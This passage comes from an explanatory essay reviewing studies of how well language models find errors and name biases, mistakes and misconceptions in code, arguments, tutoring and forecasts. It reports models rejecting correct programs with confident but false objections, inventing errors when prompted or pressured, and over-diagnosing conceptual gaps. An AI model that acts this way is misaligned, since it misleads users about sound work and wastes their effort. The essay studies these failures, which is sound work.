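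The researchers also tested whether the classifier was reacting to something odd about machine-written text. They used the same method to write a second set of arguments, each with a different form from the original fallacy. For example, a comment with a bad appeal to authority might be paired with a reasonable appeal to tradition. The classifier named the fallacy that matched the new argument's form 85.9% of the time, and the original comment's fallacy only 0.4% of the time. Oddities of machine writing would not produce that pattern. The classifier had learned to recognise an argument's form but not to judge whether the argument used it well.

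It flagged 93.5% of this second set as some kind of fallacy. Some of those flags were probably right, since people who checked 40 of the arguments confirmed only 31 as valid, so the 93.5% is not a false-alarm rate.

All these rates come from a small classifier trained for one task. Singh and colleagues also tested three general language models that had no such training, and got quite different results.

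| Model | Ordinary comments flagged | Valid arguments in a fallacy's form flagged | Difference (points) | Difference when asked only "yes or no" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% | +42.3 | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 | −25.6 |

When the models had to choose a type of fallacy or "none", the two Claude models flagged the valid lookalikes somewhat more often than ordinary comments, and Qwen3.6-27B showed no clear difference. When they only had to say whether a comment contained a fallacy, all three flagged the lookalikes less often than ordinary comments. So the classifier's large rise does not carry over to general models.

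When asked to name the type of fallacy, all three models were still much more likely to give a valid argument the original fallacy's name if it had the same form as the fallacy than if it had a different form. This matters because chatbots often answer with the name of a bias or fallacy. The models also flagged many ordinary comments, and Haiku 4.5 flagged more than half. However, none of them wrote out its reasoning before answering, and doing so might have improved the answers.

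Strictness would be less of a problem if it helped models tell good arguments from bad ones. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people and three models rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. People gave the sound comments an average of 3.84, while GPT-5.2 gave them 3.38 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 2.85. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average of 3.59 was not clearly different from the human average.

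GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated fallacious comments only about 0.7 points lower than sound ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them about 1.2 points lower. People who weren't told who wrote the comments rated the fallacious ones about 1.4 points lower, but the gap was only about 0.5 when a label said a human had written the comment. The models' stated confidence was similarly high whether or not a comment contained a fallacy, so it could not have helped a user spot a false alarm.

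### Correct work that models reject

Code allows a stricter test because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct program and a faulty one for each of more than 700 programming tasks, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models could not run the code.

The models rejected many correct programs even when they only had to answer "yes" or "no". On one set of tasks, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rejected about 26%. On a larger set, they rejected 36%, 35% and 59% respectively. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected 57% on the first set and 75% on the larger one. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be lower for current ones.

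Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given for 4,190 of these mistaken rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example that would make it fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% on a supposed error at a boundary (such as "less than" where "less than or equal to" was needed), and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about speed or style were much rarer. Most of the reasons therefore sounded like serious technical objections, and a user would have had to check the code to see they were false.

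The researchers caught many of the false alarms by running the code, a check that isn't available for most everyday reasoning. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on a set of tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either made no difference or broke something. This reduced the average false-alarm rate from 69% to 29% on the larger set of tasks, but let slightly more faulty programs through.

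False alarms were much rarer in a study of a statistics exam. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 gave to 70 students on a mock exam (*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*). The model had the instructors' solutions. They found errors in 167 pieces of feedback (7%), including 30 on correct answers. Students gave roughly 1,150 correct answers, so at most about 2.6% of them led to a false alarm. The true figure may be lower, because GPT-4 may have accepted some of those 30 answers but explained them badly.

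Ten students correctly wrote that households spent an extra 0.3021 euros on holidays for each additional euro of income. GPT-4 marked this wrong because the supplied solution was "30 cents". It had compared the wording of the answers, not their meaning, which was nearly the same. In other feedback, it used an outdated table from an earlier question or treated a yes-or-no variable about having children as the number of children. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about convincing but wrong explanations, since students are less likely to notice these than a mix-up over euros and cents.

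GPT-4 is older than any of the models in the code study, so newer models alone can't explain the lower rate. The supplied solutions and narrower questions are a more likely reason. People who ask a chatbot about their own decisions usually don't have a solution to supply or a question that narrow.

### What asking for a mistake does

A user who writes "find my mistake" implies that there is one. The cleanest way to measure the effect of this wording would be to show a model the same sound reasoning twice, once with a neutral question and once with a request to find the error. Each of the available studies tests part of this comparison.

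Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models look for grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English and varied the wording of the request. Telling a model that a passage had errors and asking it to find them, instead of asking whether there were any, made little difference. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported about 0.6 more errors per passage, and the other four models showed no clear change.

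Telling the models how many errors to expect had a much larger effect. Yang told them that a passage contained either two more or two fewer errors than it really did. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number, which was four above the lower one. The two Gemini models' counts hardly changed, though they were too low throughout. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when asked neutrally. When told that there were six, it repeated that one and added five false ones, mostly about spaces before punctuation marks.

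Every passage in Yang's study had at least three real errors, so the statement "this text contains errors" was always true. The statement had a small effect, but that doesn't show what effect it would have when a passage's reasoning is sound.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had a model check written chains of reasoning, some of which were sound and some of which left something out. Giving the model a list of error types instead of a general request raised the share of omissions it found by 48 percentage points without adding false alarms. Asking it specifically about omissions raised that share by another 11 points, but false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, and the model became worse at finding other kinds of error. The test did not involve biases, but by analogy, asking "was I overconfident?" may produce more false reports of overconfidence than asking whether anything was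 wrong.

Asking for reasons and a correction can have a similar effect. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain any rejection and fix the code, its false-alarm rate rose from 26% to 73% on one set of tasks and from 36% to 88% on a larger set. On the larger set, it rejected 451 correct programs instead of 184, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. The false-alarm rate rose less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, asking for an explanation alone reduced false alarms, but also asking for a fix raised them above the original level.

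Apostolakis and colleagues used a more forceful request, giving the 13 models correct solutions with a message from a student who was sure the answer was wrong, said that friends, a professor and the textbook all disagreed with it, and asked, "Where's the mistake?" On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the correct solutions. Being good at the problems only partly protected a model from this error. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of them but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions.

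The study didn't include a neutral question about the same correct work, so it can't separate the effect of asking for a mistake from a general tendency to find fault or from deference to the student's stated view. It does show that some current models rarely invent an error even under strong pressure, while others often do.

Theron's experiments show how adding doubt can do harm. He interrupted four small models while they were solving problems and inserted a note that gave their latest step a confidence of only 10%. When the step was wrong, the models corrected themselves 4 to 23 points more often than after a note giving 95%. When the step was right, the 10% note led them to abandon valid reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 23 points. Without a note, the confidence they reported barely changed when they made a mistake, so it did little to distinguish wrong steps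 from right ones.

Giving a model more of one's reasoning may also increase false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models reviewing completed work caught more than 99% of the errors, however much detail they saw about how the work was done. But as the detail increased, the false-alarm rate on correct work rose by 21 percentage points overall, though some models showed no rise.

### How many reported errors are real

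A model can catch most reasoning errors and still be wrong most of the times it flags one. Suppose 20 out of 100 passages contain flawed reasoning, and a model flags 80% of these but also 40% of the sound ones. It then flags 16 flawed passages and 32 sound ones, so only one in three of the passages it flags is actually flawed.

In general, if b is the share of passages that are flawed, h is the share of flawed passages that the model catches, and f is the share of sound passages that it wrongly flags, then:

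share of reports that are right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The next table keeps h at 80% and varies the other two.

| Flawed passages out of 100 | Sound passages wrongly flagged | Correct reports | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| 20 | 3% | 16 | 2.4 | 87% |
| 60 | 40% | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| 5 | 40% | 4 | 38 | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, but the false-alarm rates are realistic. Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 3% of sound mathematics solutions when it had a reference, while general models' false-alarm rates on ordinary news comments ranged from 24% to 54%. A reported error therefore deserves much more trust in a calculation with a known answer than in a prose argument.

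The chance that a reported error is real depends just as much on the share of passages that are flawed. People often ask for a diagnosis after something has gone wrong, when an error is more likely than usual, so a report is more likely to be right. But telling a model about the bad result might also make it find fault more readily, as it did with the physicians who read the same case with two endings. That would raise the false-alarm rate and cancel some of the benefit.

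A correct report must also identify the step where the error occurs. If the model in the original example identifies the right step for 85% of the errors it catches, only about 14 of its 48 reports are right about both the error and its location.

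## Naming the cause of a single error

A model that finds the wrong step in someone's reasoning still has to explain why the person took it. Cohn and colleagues tested this in the tutoring study where three models agreed more with one another than with two researchers. The researchers and the models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5) gave each of 100 excerpts from mathematics lessons one of six labels. Five were for causes of the error: uncertainty or a technical problem, numbers from a different exercise, the wrong operation, a conceptual gap, or a procedural slip. The sixth was for excerpts with too little information for a diagnosis.

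Each model received the researchers' written rules and 17 worked examples, and its final answer was the one it gave most often in three attempts. Even with this help, no model's agreement with the researchers reached a kappa of 0.70, the benchmark Cohn and colleagues had set in advance.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before they discussed their disagreements | 0.588 |
| Each model and the researchers' settled labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
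| A later Gemini model at its highest reasoning setting and the settled labels | 0.594 |
| A majority vote of the three models and the settled labels | 0.568 |
| Each pair of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |

### A lean towards the deeper cause

When the models disagreed with the researchers' label, they most often chose "conceptual gap", and this held for each of the other five labels. They chose it in 61% of their answers on procedural slips and 35% on excerpts that the researchers considered impossible to diagnose.

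The models also withheld a diagnosis too rarely, on 9–10% of the excerpts, compared with 21% for the researchers. For example, all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap in the pupil whose recording broke off mid-answer, although the pupil had correctly stated two intermediate results of a division and nothing in the transcript pointed to a wrong idea about division. When a model did withhold a diagnosis, the researchers had done the same 87% of the time.

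These figures limit how far anyone could trust a "conceptual gap" answer in this test. About 33 of the three models' 300 answers wrongly reported a conceptual gap when the excerpt showed a slip or could not be diagnosed. Even if each model had recognised all 45 real conceptual gaps, only about 80% of their "conceptual gap" answers would have been right.

The cause of a mistake matters because each cause needs a different response. Cohn and colleagues interviewed three teachers and tutors about the results. One worried that pupils who only slipped, but were repeatedly corrected as if they had misunderstood, would start to believe they were bad at mathematics. Another pointed out that reteaching a skill the pupil already has wastes lesson time.

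The sample was small and not meant to be typical. The researchers included extra examples of the three causes that were hardest to tell apart. Only six of the examples were slips, so the 61% comes from 11 of 18 answers. All the excerpts came from one tutoring company, and the researchers had already discarded 23% of a larger pool, mostly for problems such as confused speakers. The results therefore show what kind of mistake these models make, but not how often they would make it in ordinary lessons.

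### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The models agreed with one another too often for their disagreements with the researchers' labels to have been independent. The researchers agreed with each other on 71 excerpts, a kappa of 0.588, so a model with a similar kappa probably matched the settled labels on about 70. If two models each matched 70 labels and their disagreements with the labels were independent, both would match on 49 excerpts and both would differ from the labels on 9, so they could agree with each other on at most 58. Each pair actually agreed on at least 76, since raw agreement can't be lower than a positive kappa.

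Cohn and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias, which seems to explain most of the pattern better than mistakes in the researchers' labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, but that doesn't explain why the models diagnosed a pupil whose answer was missing, or why they favoured one label whatever the alternative was.

A shared bias also explains why the majority vote did no better than the best single model. Voting works by cancelling out mistakes that different judges make on different cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which examines models as judges of other models' answers, reports that panels of models disappoint because their votes are not independent. It uses a formula in which each judge is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between one judge being right and another being right. The number of correct votes then follows a beta-binomial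 distribution with

α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.6, the majority is right only 71% of the time, and even a very large panel of such judges would reach only about 72%. A user who tells three chatbots the same story and gets "optimism bias" from all of them may therefore have learned little more than they would have from the first one alone.

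### Noticing a mistake and identifying the misconception

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models that are best at noticing mistakes are also best at explaining them. It tested five small open models, which anyone can download and run, on two tasks. In the first, the models judged whether pupils' responses in tutoring dialogues contained a mistake. In the second, they saw 220 examples of wrong answers in algebra and chose the underlying misconception from a list of 55.

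| Model | Noticing mistakes (F1) | Misconception correct, plain question | Misconception correct, best of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.492 | 7.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.473 | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.438 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 | 29.1% | 33.2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.345 | 43.6% | 47.7% |

Of the five models, Mistral-7B was the best at noticing mistakes and the worst at identifying misconceptions. Phi-4 was the worst at noticing mistakes but the second best at identifying misconceptions. Five models are too few to establish how the two skills relate in general, and the tests used different material, but the results show that a model can score well at noticing mistakes and poorly at explaining them.

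The best result, 54.5%, is far above the 1.8% that guessing would produce. But the model still named the wrong misconception almost half the time, even though the right one was always on the list. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own reasoning provides no such list. Larger current models would probably do better, since these five models are tiny by late-2026 standards.

Giving a model more of the conversation did not reliably help it notice mistakes. The five models judged an average of 80% of responses to be wrong when they saw the full dialogue, up from 56% when they saw only the last response. They caught more real mistakes but recognised only 20% of the correct responses as correct, down from 44%. On two other collections, in which every response was wrong, the same change looked like an improvement.

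Lee and colleagues then tested whether the right diagnosis made tutoring more effective. A model played a pupil with a particular misconception, and each of the five models tutored it. In one condition, the tutor received the correct diagnosis, and in another, it received a wrong diagnosis that named a different misconception of the same broad type. After tutoring, the simulated pupil solved a new problem in 76.6% of dialogues when the tutor had the correct diagnosis and in 80.8% when it had the wrong one. The difference could have been due to chance.

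The tutors may not have used the diagnosis, or general help may have been enough for the simulated pupil, which solved only 6.6% of the problems without tutoring. The same model simulated the pupil and judged the answers, although two judge models from other companies gave similar results. Real pupils might respond differently. Still, the simulated pupil improved just as much after a false diagnosis as after a true one, so improvement did not confirm the diagnosis, just as it did not for the residents who improved after slowing down.

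### Generate, retrieve and rerank

Models can also struggle to pick the right cause from a long list. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, worked with 922 real conversations, for which tutors had recorded 546 different misconceptions. Given a conversation and the whole list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the right misconception first less often than a keyword-matching program did. The researchers therefore divided the task into three steps.

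1. **Generate.** A language model reads the question, the pupil's answer and the conversation, without seeing the list. It writes a short description of a misconception that could explain the answer.
2. **Retrieve.** A second program, called an embedding model, converts this description and every misconception on the list into long series of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should receive similar numbers, so the program can quickly pick out the closest matches.
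3. **Rerank.** A language model compares the description with this shortlist and puts the candidates in order, considering the mathematical concept, the type of error and the flaw in the reasoning. The top candidate becomes the diagnosis.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last step moved the right misconception to first place in 73 of 229 cases. The full method beat the simpler ones, and a small model with extra training on the tutors' labels did about as well as the much larger Claude model or better. When Lee and colleagues tried the same approach, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 7.7% to 25.5% but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 54.5% to 51.8%.

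A diagnosis may rest on little evidence, as one of the conversations shows. A pupil had chosen 14 as the value of 7². The tutor explained that 7² meant multiplying 7 by itself, the pupil answered "49", and the conversation soon ended. The tutor labelled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the model labelled it as multiplying the base by the exponent.

Both explanations lead to 14 for 7² because the exponent is 2. They would lead to different answers for 7³, where someone who multiplies the base by the exponent would answer 21. Nobody asked the pupil that question, and the pupil never described how they reached 14, so the conversation gives no reason to prefer the tutor's label. The pupil may also have guessed or read the question carelessly. An evaluation that treats the tutor's label as correct can penalise a model for giving an equally good explanation.

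The opposite problem arises when two descriptions sound alike but refer to different errors. In one case, the method's diagnosis was that a pupil mistook the gradient of a line for its horizontal change, while the tutor's was that the pupil mistook it for the point where the line crosses the vertical axis. Both descriptions concern gradients, but a pupil would need a different explanation for each error. Mitton and colleagues warn that similar wording does not guarantee the same mathematical meaning. Their extra training also made the models' descriptions shorter and more like the tutors', so a closer match in wording may partly reflect better imitation of the tutors' style.

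The models had no option to decline to diagnose in this test. Mitton and colleagues kept only conversations in which a tutor had rated the misconception 75% or 100% likely. This made the labels more reliable, but it removed the uncertain cases, where the models Cohn and colleagues studied had often diagnosed too readily.

### Words that look like a bias

The same difficulty arises in naming cognitive biases, a less orderly subject. Fettach and De Bie compared six models with two trained annotators on nine biases that news articles can trigger in a reader. The test shows what models respond to when they look for bias in a text. It can't show whether they recognise bias in a person's own thinking, because it doesn't measure whether the author was biased, and the annotators were told not to infer the author's intentions.

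The models did fairly well at deciding which triggers an article contained. After seeing ten worked examples, they scored an F1 of 0.64 to 0.69, while the two annotators scored 0.75 against each other. The models were much worse at finding the passages responsible. The best model scored 0.22, while the annotators scored 0.50 against each other. No model identified an article's exact set of triggers more than 13% of the time, compared with 36% for the annotators.

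The mistakes suggest why. The models reported too many triggers of three kinds that come with recognisable words. On average, they found negativity bias, which gives bad news undue weight, in 39 articles, compared with 23 in the final human labels. They found authority bias in 30 instead of 19, and declinism, the belief that things were better in the past, in about 10 instead of 6. Only 9% of the passages they marked for these three biases matched a passage in the human labels, and 61% were in text that the human labels did not link to any bias.

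Fettach and De Bie checked whether these unmatched passages contained an obvious cue, such as a negative word, a mention of an expert or a reference to the past. They compared the passages with random stretches of text of the same length.

| Bias trigger | Unmatched passages containing the cue | Random text containing the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias | 59% | 20% |
| Authority bias | 59% | 26% |
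| Declinism | 35% | 11% |

It is reasonable to check for these cues, since many real triggers also contain them, but the models wrongly treated a cue as sufficient. A negative word shows negativity bias only if the article gives bad news disproportionate weight, and judging that requires reading the rest of the article.

The models received only a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a full set of rules, so better instructions might narrow the gap. But the overall scores overstate the models' ability, because one very common trigger, the repetition of a claim, was easy to get right. Without it, the models' best score for locating triggers fell to 0.16, while the annotators' score fell only to 0.44.

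The same weakness could easily affect a diagnosis of someone's own reasoning. "I was sure it would work" sounds overconfident, but the person may have had excellent grounds for being sure. If a model names a bias but cites the wrong sentence, or one that only sounds biased, it has not given good evidence for its diagnosis.

### What stable answers prove

A user who doubts a diagnosis may ask the same model again. If the answer changes each time, at least some of the answers must be wrong or incomplete, but an answer that stays the same is harder to interpret.

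GPT-4 labelled distorted thinking far more consistently than the experts whom Sharma and colleagues consulted. Over five runs under each of several settings, agreement between runs (kappa) was 0.71 to 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.52 to 0.63 for the newer GPT-4o. Under the most consistent setting, more than 90% of the messages received at least one label that appeared in all five runs.

Part of this stability comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Both models were more consistent at the lower of the two temperatures. Lowering it further would make almost any model give the same answer more often, whether that answer was right or wrong.

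One message came from a mother whose five-year-old daughter had reported hearing voices. When the models had to choose the main distortion, GPT-4 chose "personalization" (taking undue responsibility for events) in all ten runs, while GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its ten. At least one model was therefore wrong every time, though its consistency would have made it seem dependable to someone who consulted only that model.

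Sharma and colleagues also trained a smaller model on GPT-4's labels and another on the original human ones. The model trained on GPT-4's labels scored an F1 of 0.56 at naming the main distortion in new messages, while the one trained on human labels scored 0.38. Some of that difference arises because the two sets of labels use the categories in different proportions, but the model trained on GPT-4's labels still scored higher after a correction for chance.

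This is good evidence that GPT-4's labels follow a pattern another model can learn, but it does not show that the pattern is correct, because Sharma and colleagues scored each small model against labels from the same source as its training labels. If GPT-4 had labelled every message containing "always" as overgeneralisation, the small model would have learned that rule easily and scored very well.

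Sharma and colleagues argue that reliability is a necessary first step towards validity, and they are right that a diagnosis which changes at random is of little use. But asking an identical question again tests only for random variation. It can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and it may not reveal how the model reacts to an irrelevant change. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models tested, reversed 14.7% of its verdicts about which of two answers was better when the answers swapped places.

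### When people check a label that a model has proposed

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports much higher agreement about biases than any of these studies. It analysed 1,532 comments that AI accounts had secretly posted on a Reddit debating forum. A language model, Llama 3.3, labelled the comments for eight cognitive biases, and two people checked about 400 of its labels. Kappa was 0.835 between the two people, and 0.895 and 0.920 between the model and each of them. Kappa was close to zero among the physicians who looked for biases in the same medical cases.

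The procedure explains much of the difference. The raters saw the model's label for each comment and marked whether it was correct, rather than labeling the comments from scratch. Jaidka and Ahmed changed a label only when a rater objected. Raters who accepted every label would therefore have agreed perfectly with the model and with each other.

In the published figures, the first rater rejected 21 of the labels and the second rejected 16, but only two labels were rejected by both. The raters agreed on 91.7% of the labels overall, nearly always because both accepted what the model had proposed. If each had chosen which labels to reject at random, they would have agreed on 91.1%.

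The model may have been right almost every time, leaving few real mistakes for the raters to agree on. Jaidka and Ahmed had also tightened the definitions after an earlier round, for example by telling the model not to label a comment that merely described someone else's bias. But they used the same sample to revise and test the definitions, and they acknowledge that accuracy on new comments could be lower. To find out how much the proposed labels influenced the raters, other people would have to label the same comments without seeing the model's answers.

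The experts in Sharma and colleagues' study saw two conflicting labels without knowing which came from the model, and they agreed far less (κ = 0.20). The messages they judged were unusually hard, so the two studies are not a controlled comparison. Still, the difference suggests that experts may agree with a plausible label only because they have not seen a plausible alternative.

Expert approval can also mislead if the experts judge only whether an explanation is plausible. In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) used GPT-4o to explain why medical students got quiz questions wrong. For each question, the model received the most common wrong answer and the transcript of the relevant lecture, and suggested misconceptions that could have led to that answer. Experts in immunology and physiology rated its suggestions "Excellent" for 45 of 48 questions (94%).

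The correct answer to one question was a cancer treatment that uses antibodies to release a brake on immune cells, but many students chose a vaccine that stimulates those cells directly. The model suggested that they were confusing the two ways of activating the cells. The suggestion is sensible, and a teacher could use it to plan a lesson. But nobody asked the students how they chose their answers, and the experts judged only whether a student might reasonably hold the misconception, not whether these students did.

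The experts were also co-authors of the study, and only one of them rated each subject. For the three suggestions rated below "Excellent", the expert's comments pointed to places where students might not have read the instructions properly. The model's own instructions had limited it to conceptual explanations. Asking a chatbot "which bias did I show?" sets a similarly narrow task, and the chatbot can name a plausible bias even when the person just misread an email.

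### Does knowing the outcome change a model's diagnosis?

Physicians reported about twice as many biases in the same doctor's reasoning when the case ended badly. No published study appears to have tested language models this way, by giving them the same decision with a good and a bad ending and asking them to diagnose the reasoning. The available evidence comes from related tasks.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of hindsight bias in which a model assesses other people's estimates of a quantity, with or without being given the true value. The model shows hindsight bias if its assessment moves towards the true value when that value is given. The comparison is clean, but it covers estimates of a number rather than the faults a model finds in a decision.

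*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on how knowing an outcome affects judgements of legal responsibility, and found much larger effects in models than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models changed their judgements of medical cases when they saw the complete timeline. These results make it more likely that knowing the outcome also affects how models diagnose reasoning errors. However, assigning responsibility is a different task from naming the cause of an error, and models have changed a great deal since 2024.

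Nakayashiki tested whether models learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. He created 256 routine tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that could do the job. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. A model read about an agent that chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson for future use. In a new session, the same model saw the lesson, the result of the previous run and both tools' full records, and chose a tool for the next run.

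One more failure should hardly matter for a tool that has worked 144 times out of 180, because it lowers the success rate only from 80.0% to 79.6%. Yet the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading a lesson drawn from the failure. They did so in only 0.4% of cases when the lesson was written after a success. The rate was also 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, even though the models still knew about the failure, so the failure did little harm without the lesson a model had drawn from it.

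The 11 models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading the lesson from the failure, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 27.7% of cases and Qwen 3.8 Max in 39.1%. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 wrote that the failure was "expected variance" and did not show the choice was wrong. A fair reviewer would need to make the same judgement about a project that finished late after an 80% forecast that it would be on time.

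Some choices of the worse tool may have been defensible. In half of the tasks, the record did not include a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so a recent failure could have been a sign that the tool had just developed a fault. The lesson had an effect of about 18 percentage points in those tasks, compared with about 4 in the tasks that included the statement.

The instructions for writing the lesson also contributed. Nakayashiki used a published set that has separate instructions for successes and failures, and the failure instruction asks for ways to recover. When he added an instruction to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand, the rate of choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. When he used the same instruction after both outcomes and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change, the rate fell to 3.1%. This second version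 made two changes at once, so the experiment can't show which helped more. The experiment also measured the models' next choice, not their diagnosis of the last one, and a model could advise switching tools without diagnosing the original decision as a mistake.

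## Inferring a lasting bias from a record of decisions

It takes a series of a person's forecasts to show that they tend to be too optimistic. Even a correct explanation of one late project would not show this.

### Calibration

The usual way to check such a series is to measure calibration. A well-calibrated person's 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time, and their 60% forecasts about 60% of the time. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives more weight to fuller bins:

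ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average forecast in bin k − share of events in bin k that happened|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k and N is the total.

This formula ignores the direction of the gaps. To find the direction, researchers subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each forecast and average the results. The average is positive if the person tends to overestimate, but it can be zero even when there are gaps. Suppose someone says 90% for events that happen 80% of the time, and equally often says 10% for events that happen 20% of the time. Their forecasts are too extreme, but the errors cancel out. They are overconfident but not optimistic, although a reader who saw only the 90% forecasts would probably call them an optimist.

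Calibration curves can also mislead when a bin contains few forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures the calibration of three language models' own forecasts, and one model's curve has a spike between 50% and 60%. Only three questions fell in that bin and all three events happened, so the paper attributes the spike to the small sample. If three independent events each have a 55% chance, all three will happen about one time in six.

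### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose a person has made 20 independent forecasts at 80%, and 14 of the events happened. That is a success rate of 70%, which looks like overconfidence. But if the person is perfectly calibrated, the chance of 14 or fewer successes is

P(X ≤ 14) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.8ⁱ × 0.2²⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to 14, ≈ 0.20

One in five perfectly calibrated people would therefore have a record this bad or worse. The record is still weak evidence of overconfidence, because exactly 14 successes are 1.76 times as likely if the true rate is 70% as if it is 80%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 64% confident that the true rate is 70%.

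A stricter judge might diagnose overconfidence only if a calibrated person would have less than a 5% chance of doing as badly. With 20 forecasts, that means getting 12 or fewer right. But a person whose true rate is 70% has only a 23% chance of scoring that low, so the stricter test would miss most people with this degree of overconfidence.

The number of forecasts needed for a good test is approximately

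n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true rate. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits false findings to 5% in a test for overconfidence only, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting it. For 80% and 70%, the formula gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.458) / 0.1]² ≈ 109

So it takes about 110 forecasts, all made at 80%, to tell these two people apart. Severe overconfidence takes fewer forecasts to detect, about 30 if only 60% of the events happen.

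These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but the outcomes of one person's projects often aren't. A single unreliable supplier can delay five of them. If the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, then n forecasts provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 forecasts provide about as much information as seven independent ones.

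### Picking out the most striking pattern

The calculation above tests one suspicion that the judge had before looking at the record. Someone who asks a chatbot "what do I tend to get wrong?" has not named a suspicion. The model could find that they are overconfident about deadlines, about budgets, after a success or when working with friends. If a person has none of ten such tendencies, and each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is

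1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

There are many more than ten candidate biases. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a review of 108 studies, lists 41 for which researchers have a task that scores individuals. Forty-one independent tests would produce at least one false finding 88% of the time. Tests on the same record usually overlap, which tends to lower this risk, but it still grows with the number of patterns considered.

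Researchers can account for running several tests by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With ten tests, the threshold for each is 0.5%, and z₁ rises to 2.576. The table shows how this changes the number of 80% forecasts needed.

| True success rate of 80% forecasts | One planned test | One of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | about 420 | about 780 |
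| 70% | about 110 | about 200 |
| 60% | about 30 | about 50 |

A model that reads a short record and reports the most striking pattern does not correct for the number of other patterns it could have reported. It also may not apply anything like a 5% significance threshold, so its rate of false findings is unknown. The pattern may still be real, but testing it independently requires new decisions rather than the ones that suggested it.

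### Records made of failures

People have more reason to ask about a failure than a success, so the cases they give a chatbot are unlikely to be a fair sample. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person makes 100 forecasts at 80%. They describe half of their 20 failures to a chatbot, but only a tenth of their 80 successes. If s is the share of successes they submit and f the share of failures, the success rate in the record is

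ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

The chatbot receives 18 forecasts made with 80% confidence, of which only eight came true. A fair sample from a calibrated person would look this bad less than once in a thousand times. Even the stricter test would easily classify this person as overconfident, although they are not.

If the person chose the cases in the same way, a longer record would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has the same problem, because the person chose what to discuss in those too.

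### Bias, information and noise

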